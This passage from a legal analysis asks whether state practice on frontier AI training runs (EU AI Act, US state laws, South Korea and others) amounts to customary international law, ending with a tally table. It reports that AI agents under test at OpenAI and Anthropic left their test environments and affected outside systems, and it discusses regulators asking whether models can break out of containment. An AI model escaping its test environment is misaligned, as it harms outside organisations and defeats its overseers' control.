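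The European Commission takes a narrower view of internal use. It counts such use as placing a model on the market if the model is used in a process that is essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. Pistillo accepts that the Act may cover internal use, but concludes that research and testing before that use arguably remain exempt. He adds that the meaning of own use "in the Union" is unclear. A company might meet that condition if staff in a Paris office had access to the model, but perhaps not if all its users were in San Francisco.

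Article 2(6) separately exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. To interpret this exemption, Pistillo looks to EU chemicals law, which regulates experiments more lightly if they take place under controlled conditions and use less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to study a particular failure would be exempt, but a frontier model that helps to build its commercial successor would not. He admits that scale is an imperfect guide, because some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous. The requirement of controlled conditions is more useful, since a company that loses control of a model during an experiment would struggle to show that it met this requirement.

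### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

These provisions may soon be tested in practice. In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing left their test environments and affected other organisations' systems. By 31 July, the European Commission was in talks with both companies, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In its first requests to leading developers, the AI Office had asked whether they run models in environments the models cannot break out of. Those questions suggest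 that the Commission thinks the Act covers at least some testing.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. Legal experts had questioned this theory in October because both incidents happened during tests.

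The Commission may struggle to make its case against OpenAI. Andrš notes that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. If OpenAI never meant to release that model, the Commission cannot rely on the early notification duty alone. It would have to show that OpenAI's internal use counted as placing the model on the market, or base its case on another model involved in the incident. Article 2(8) protects only testing done before a model reaches the market, so it would not cover new tests of a model already on the market.

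Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could also argue that a test lost the exemption once the agent reached outside systems. However, the Act defines real-world testing as a trial outside a laboratory or simulated environment to gather data, and an accident fits that definition poorly.

The duty to report incidents raises the same issue. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report on an earlier testing incident, in May, so the Commission must believe that the duty can apply during tests. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, agrees that OpenAI's July incident was reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

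A finding that either company failed to assess its risks during testing would be evidence that the EU supervises the development of frontier models as an activity, and much better evidence than the Act's text. If the EU's Court of Justice instead accepted the wider exemption, the notification duty would look more like early warning about a product. The Commission's present position already counts as official EU practice, but a contrary judgment would greatly reduce its weight.

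Even if the Commission wins, it may have trouble preventing another incident. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could say it had shut down the model involved and was using a different one. He wants regulators to spell out what they may require, possibly including limits on internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. Such orders would regulate how companies test models and come much closer to the preventive measures that the Prevention Articles call on states to take.

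Gori notes that under EU product liability law, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asks whether an AI company should be able to use the same excuse when its system escapes, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent the escape. The second approach would resemble a due diligence test.

### Whose safety the laws protect

According to Stanciuc, the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the incidents had affected any organisation based in the EU. The Act's definition of systemic risk and its duty to assess such risks both refer to the Union, which gives the Commission a reason to ask. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes the Act's benefits as greater confidence for people and businesses "across the EU".

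The Act's scope suggests, even more strongly than its definitions, that it was not designed to prevent harm abroad. Its duties depend on the EU market, so a French company that trained a model in France and sold it only in Brazil would appear to have none of them. That company would be a main concern of a law meant to prevent harm abroad. Under the Prevention Articles, France would still be the state of origin if the training run was hazardous.

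The duties in Biden's order did not depend on where a company sold its model. But the order's definition of a dangerous model referred to national economic security and national public health or safety, so it mainly described harm to the United States.

The state laws have the widest definition of harm. Their shared threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries applies wherever the victims live. A gas leak that killed 60 people in Canada could qualify if a frontier model contributed to it in one of the ways the law lists. New York's territorial limit concerns where the company works on the model, not where the victims are.

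This makes the state laws better evidence that large AI accidents, including those abroad, are foreseeable. It is weak evidence that legislators were thinking of foreigners, because a drafter who writes "50 people" may have seen no need to add a location, and California's findings emphasise benefits to its own residents.

### The search for notice to other governments

None of the four sets of rules requires a government to warn a foreign state about a training run or an incident. Reports under Biden's order were confidential, which would have made them harder to share. New York may, but does not have to, pass incident reports to "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include foreign governments.

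The state laws come closest to requiring a warning abroad in their rule for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which may be a police or public safety agency with jurisdiction. If a model endangered people in Vancouver, that authority could plausibly be the Canadian police. The warning would still come from the company, so it would not be an example of one country notifying another.

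The European Commission's role is harder to classify because it acts for 27 member states. When a developer in Sweden notifies the Commission, it notifies a body that also acts for Poland and Portugal. Serious incident reports also go to national authorities where appropriate, and those authorities can ask the AI Office to request technical documentation from a developer for them.

This arrangement gives EU members some of the protection that notice between states is meant to provide. It is poor evidence of a general duty to notify, because the developer rather than a state sends the information, and because EU members have agreed to pool their supervision in a common institution. States outside the EU, such as Canada, Japan and Kenya, have no such institution.

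The EU also gets information about most frontier models by a route the Prevention Articles did not anticipate. Article 8 would require the United States to tell European governments about a dangerous activity on its territory, but under the AI Act the Commission demands the information directly from American companies as a condition of selling in Europe. The Commission obtained its details of the summer incidents this way, and no public account suggests that the United States sent it a formal notice. A country with a small market has much less power to make foreign developers answer its questions.

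### Whether preventing a catastrophe protects everyone

Defenders of the laws can reply that a measure against catastrophe protects foreigners even if it never mentions them. A developer that prevents the theft of a model able to design a virus reduces the danger in Nairobi as well as in Los Angeles. The duty of prevention concerns a state's conduct rather than its motives, so a government can take proper care of its neighbours even if it intends only to protect its own voters.

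This reply is right about the general duty in article 3. If a foreign government sued the United States over an AI disaster, the United States could cite California's safety frameworks as real precautions, whatever the legislature's reasons for them. The reply is less convincing for measures that work through the market. A recall from the EU would protect Europeans who might have used the model, but the developer could keep selling it elsewhere. A developer that assesses risks only "at Union level" might also overlook a danger that is worse abroad, such as a cyberattack on a type of hospital software that Europe no longer uses.

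The reply fails for the duties to assess and notify. An assessment limited to one market leaves out other countries, and no domestic safety measure can replace a warning to their governments.

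## Whether the practice is widespread and consistent

Claim (a), that a new customary rule requires states to notify or license large training runs, needs a general practice. The EU and three American states are not enough to establish one, so supporters of the claim have to look at what other governments do. According to the United Nations commentary on the 2018 Conclusions, the states taking part in the practice should include those that had an opportunity to apply the alleged rule. This helps the claim a little, because most countries have never hosted a very large training run, so their lack of rules is weak evidence against a custom. But it also makes the practice of the few countries that do host such runs far more important than that of the rest.

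### Where the largest models come from

In mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, listed 33 models that had probably taken at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. American companies developed 26 of them, Chinese companies four, the French company Mistral two and the Saudi oil company Aramco one.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* covers "notable" models, a wider class that includes influential models of any size. It counts 50 such models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Development is even more concentrated at the frontier. By Epoch AI's measure of capabilities, American developers have produced every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months.

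These figures show who develops the models, but duties under the Prevention Articles depend on where an activity takes place and who has jurisdiction or control over it. If an American company trained a model in a Norwegian data centre, Norway would be a state of origin even though both lists would count the model as American. The location of the chips is a useful check on where training happens. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Companies also use these chips to run finished models, so the shares are only a rough guide to training.

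### Which states are specially affected

The United States and China are the states most involved in AI training, so they are specially affected on any reading of the term. Poleg finds in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that they account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models in data up to August 2026. If American companies moved all their training to Canada, Canada would become a specially affected state, and the case for including the United States would depend on its control of the companies.

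South Korea and France are weaker candidates. Each has companies that develop advanced models, but on a much smaller scale.

States that might suffer the harm could also qualify. Under the United Nations commentary, assessing a rule on foreign investment would involve looking at both the countries that export capital and those that receive it. By analogy, a rule on training runs would concern the countries where a model could cause a disaster as well as the country that trained it. But an engineered virus or a self-copying program could reach almost any country. The commentary recognizes that in many cases virtually all states are equally affected, in which case this part of the test does not distinguish between them.

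A customary rule on large training runs would be very hard to establish unless both the United States and China took part. Even if fifty countries with no frontier developers passed identical laws, most of these training runs would still fall outside the practice.

### South Korea's safety duty

Outside the EU and the United States, the closest parallel is South Korea's AI Framework Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) translates Article 32 of the Act, which applies to AI systems above a compute threshold that the government sets by decree. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and submit the results of this work to the Minister of Science and ICT.

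The duty is binding and concerns catastrophic risk. According to Digital Today, it is meant to prevent major damage if highly advanced AI becomes uncontrollable. It applies only to systems that meet the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, use cutting-edge technology and pose a risk that could broadly and significantly affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights.

The Act's criteria may cover almost no models. Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met them when the Act took effect. Yet Epoch AI had already estimated that xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is above the Act's compute threshold. Either the government doubted such estimates or it thought the model failed one of the other two criteria.

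The estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, well below the Korean threshold of 10²⁶, but Park cites a later Epoch AI figure of 3.8 × 10²⁶, well above it. Park confirms that no Korean model had reached the threshold by early 2026. A rule that burdens none of a country's own companies is weak evidence that the country felt obliged to adopt it.

Enforcement is also light. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,300), and a company faces it only after ignoring an order to correct the problem. The government promised at least a year without fines and said it would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations.

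Article 32 does not require notice before training. The Act defines an AI developer as someone who develops *and provides* AI, so a company that trained a model but did not release it might have no obligations. The Act also exempts AI that serves only national defence or security, whereas the duty of prevention in the Prevention Articles covers a state's own activities as well as private ones.

The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the ministry chose its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in view of international regulatory trends, and cites the EU and California thresholds. Jie reports that a deputy minister, Kim Kyeong-man, told reporters Korea was starting from "the most basic level of global consensus". This is the closest any of these governments has come to describing frontier AI rules as a shared international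 standard. But a government can follow a trend to spare its companies conflicting rules, and Kim did not say that international law required Korea to follow this one.

Korean practice could become stronger. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*, counted nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. This would bring Korea closer to the EU's power of designation, but until the legislature passes the bill, it shows only what some lawmakers want. In November, Korea's national AI strategy committee decided to revise the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, with separate legislation for defence and security (김, 2026, in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선*).

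### China, Japan, the United Kingdom and India

China has binding AI rules, but they serve a different purpose. Park lists separate regulations on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of synthetic content, all of which took effect between 2022 and 2025. The generative AI measures of 2023 require providers to uphold "core socialist values". A provider whose service can influence public opinion or mobilise society must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities.

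That process gives officials more control before release than any of the American state laws does. But it is poor evidence for claim (a), because it applies when a service can influence the public, regardless of the size of the training run. The measures also exempt developers that do not offer their services to the public in mainland China, so a company could train a very large model for internal use without being covered. A group of Chinese scholars proposed a general AI law in 2024, but Park thinks it is unlikely to be adopted.

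In the *Lotus* case (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice looked for precedents "offering a close analogy to the case under consideration". By that standard, these rules should not simply be added to the total. A filing duty designed mainly to control what chatbots tell the public is not closely analogous to a duty to report a training run in case the model could help someone build a weapon.

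Japan passed a statute in 2025 whose main purpose is to promote the development and use of AI. It has no compute threshold and relies on government guidance, cooperation and international norms rather than regulation and penalties.

The United Kingdom has no general AI law. Its 2023 white paper promised to regulate AI according to the outcomes of particular uses, and stated that the government would "not assign rules or risk levels to entire sectors or technologies". A compute threshold for training runs would contradict that policy. In December 2026 the government again declined to legislate, despite a series of warnings about AI. *AI 경고 쏟아져도 독자 규제법 선 그은 英* (진, 2026) attributes this to a fear that a British law would only make the country lose access to the most advanced models. That fear is to be expected in a country that depends on foreign developers, but it would be an odd reason not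 to legislate if the government thought international law obliged it to act.

India's position is the most explicit. Its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 favor having existing sectoral authorities regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. They conclude that India does not need a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks". The guidelines are not binding and have no compute threshold.

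Under the 2018 Conclusions, a failure to act counts as practice only if it is deliberate. Britain and India meet that condition because both considered AI legislation and explained why they did not want it. Their choice counts against a general practice of regulating training runs. Inaction by a government that has never discussed the question is harder to count this way.

The record of other governments is mixed. ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026) reported in November that Australia was planning legislation on risk assessments and incident reports for advanced AI. Canada's proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. Vietnam and Peru have general AI laws in force, but Park describes laws of this type as applying uniform rules to many uses of AI. Such laws differ from a duty that depends on the size of a training run.

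### How to count the European Union

If the EU's notification duty counts as the practice of 27 states, it provides most of the support for a general practice. The 2018 Conclusions equate an organisation's practice with that of its members most clearly where the members have transferred exclusive powers to it. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models do not fit that description easily, because they rest on the EU's power over the internal market, which the EU treaties list as shared with its members.

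An organisation's practice can also count if its members have given it powers functionally equivalent to those of a state. The AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so the Commission does for all 27 countries what a national regulator would otherwise do for one. The United Nations commentary also gives more weight to an organisation's practice when the organisation acts on behalf of many members or with their endorsement. Member governments endorsed the Act when they adopted it in the Council.

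A sceptic could exclude the EU's practice. An international organisation's practice counts towards a customary rule only if the rule is addressed to organisations themselves or its subject matter falls within the organisation's mandate. The claimed custom is about protecting other countries from dangerous activities, but the EU regulated frontier models to make its own market work.

The EU is best treated as one actor whose practice carries more weight than an ordinary state's. The objection above goes too far, because the relevant practice is supervising developers, which the EU plainly has a mandate to do. But counting 27 separate states would give the EU too much weight, because the members took one decision together and none can now repeal the duty on its own. Even 27 states would come from a single region and make up only 14% of the UN's 193 members.

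### How to count the United States

The laws of California, New York and Illinois count as conduct of the United States, because a country's conduct includes that of its territorial units. But together they count as the practice of only one country, and federal practice usually carries more weight. The United Nations commentary gives particular weight to the national executive, which represents the country abroad.

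The US federal executive required reports on large training runs in 2023, dropped the requirement within 15 months and has since opposed AI regulation by individual US states. Supporters of claim (a) could cite the International Court of Justice's 1951 *Fisheries* case between Britain and Norway. The Court gave little weight to "the few uncertainties or contradictions" in Norway's practice, because conditions had varied over a long period. The American reversal is a greater inconsistency, because it ended the federal duty altogether.

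Federal measures since then are harder to classify. State practice includes administrative guidance to private companies, so the government's request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6 counts even though there was no formal order. The letter that restricted Anthropic's models was private, but other governments learned of it when the models went offline. Both measures concerned access to finished models, so neither is a precedent for supervising a training run.

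State practice need not be public, as long as other states know of it. The secret framework for testing models before release could therefore count as practice in relation to Britain and Japan if the United States showed it to them in confidence. Governments that have not seen the framework cannot accept or reject its details as law. The same limit would apply to any private instructions that the Chinese government gives Chinese developers.

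Overall, American practice supports a duty to collect some safety information from frontier developers, but it does not consistently support a duty to make them report training runs. The federal government expressly disclaims licensing. Counting the United States as simply "for" a custom would hide that disagreement.

### The two thresholds and the ten-mile rule

The *Fisheries* case is also the best precedent on differing thresholds. Norway had reserved fishing grounds by drawing straight lines along its coast, some across the mouths of wide bays. Britain argued that customary law limited lines across bays to ten miles. The Court rejected the ten-mile rule because states had adopted different limits.

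The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, whereas Korea and the three American states use 10²⁶. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, 25 have a numerical estimate of training compute. Only two of those, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are above 10²⁶, and the other 23 reach only the EU's threshold. If the claimed custom included either number, it would fail for the same reason as the ten-mile rule.

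Developers keep increasing the size of their training runs, so more of the leading models will pass both thresholds, and the difference between the thresholds will matter less for those models. But Epoch AI warns that this growth will mean that regulators who use compute thresholds have to either deal with many models or keep raising the thresholds. If the EU and the United States raised theirs at different times, the thresholds could diverge again.

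Supporters of claim (a) can rely on the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, which concerned the prohibition on the use of force. The Court held that states' conduct need only be generally consistent with a customary rule, not in "absolutely rigorous conformity" with it, as long as states treat inconsistent conduct as a breach. On this view, governments could agree that they must supervise the largest training runs and still choose different thresholds.

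The reply works against an objection based on the numbers alone, but it is less successful against one based on the differences in what the laws require. The EU requires notice of a training run, the American states require published safety plans and incident reports, and Korea requires the results of a developer's safety work. The laws share a duty to give the authorities or the public some safety information, which is much less than claim (a) asserts.

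*Nicaragua* also concerned a rule that states already recognised, so governments accused of breaking it usually defended their conduct. Britain and India have not defended their lack of a law on training runs, and no government appears to have accused them of a breach. Their conduct looks like an ordinary policy choice, so *Nicaragua* gives no reason to disregard it.

Even if a rule emerged, a state that had consistently objected to it from the start might not be bound. In *Fisheries*, the Court added that the ten-mile rule would not have applied to Norway anyway, because Norway had always opposed it. The United States could try a similar argument based on its rejection of global AI governance, but Biden's reporting duty and US state laws would make it hard to show that the country had objected throughout.

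### Two ways to tally the practice

The generous count below includes any binding rule that depends on training compute and addresses grave harm. It counts the EU as 27 states, and it counts the United States because three of its states have such laws. The strict count includes only rules that apply nationally or across the EU and require developers to tell the authorities about a large training run. It counts the EU once, as an organisation. Under either count, no country requires official permission before a large training run or requires that other governments be notified of one.

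On a generous count, 29 states follow the practice, or about 15% of the members of the United Nations. That count includes the United States only because of laws that the federal government opposes, and it excludes China, the other country most involved in developing frontier AI. The entries for China, Japan and India reflect their rules in early 2026.

| Actor | Main rule | Generous count | Strict count |
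|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Binding duty to notify the European Commission above 10²⁵ FLOP | 27 states | One organisation |
| United States | Three state laws above 10²⁶ operations; no general federal duty | 1 state | 0 |
| South Korea | Binding safety duty above 10²⁶ FLOP, with two further criteria | 1 state | 0 |
| China | Binding assessment and filing for influential public services, mainly to control content | 0 | 0 |
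| Japan | Statute that promotes AI, without penalties | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | No general AI law | 0 | 0 |
| India | Non-binding guidelines | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **29 states** | **One organisation, no states** |
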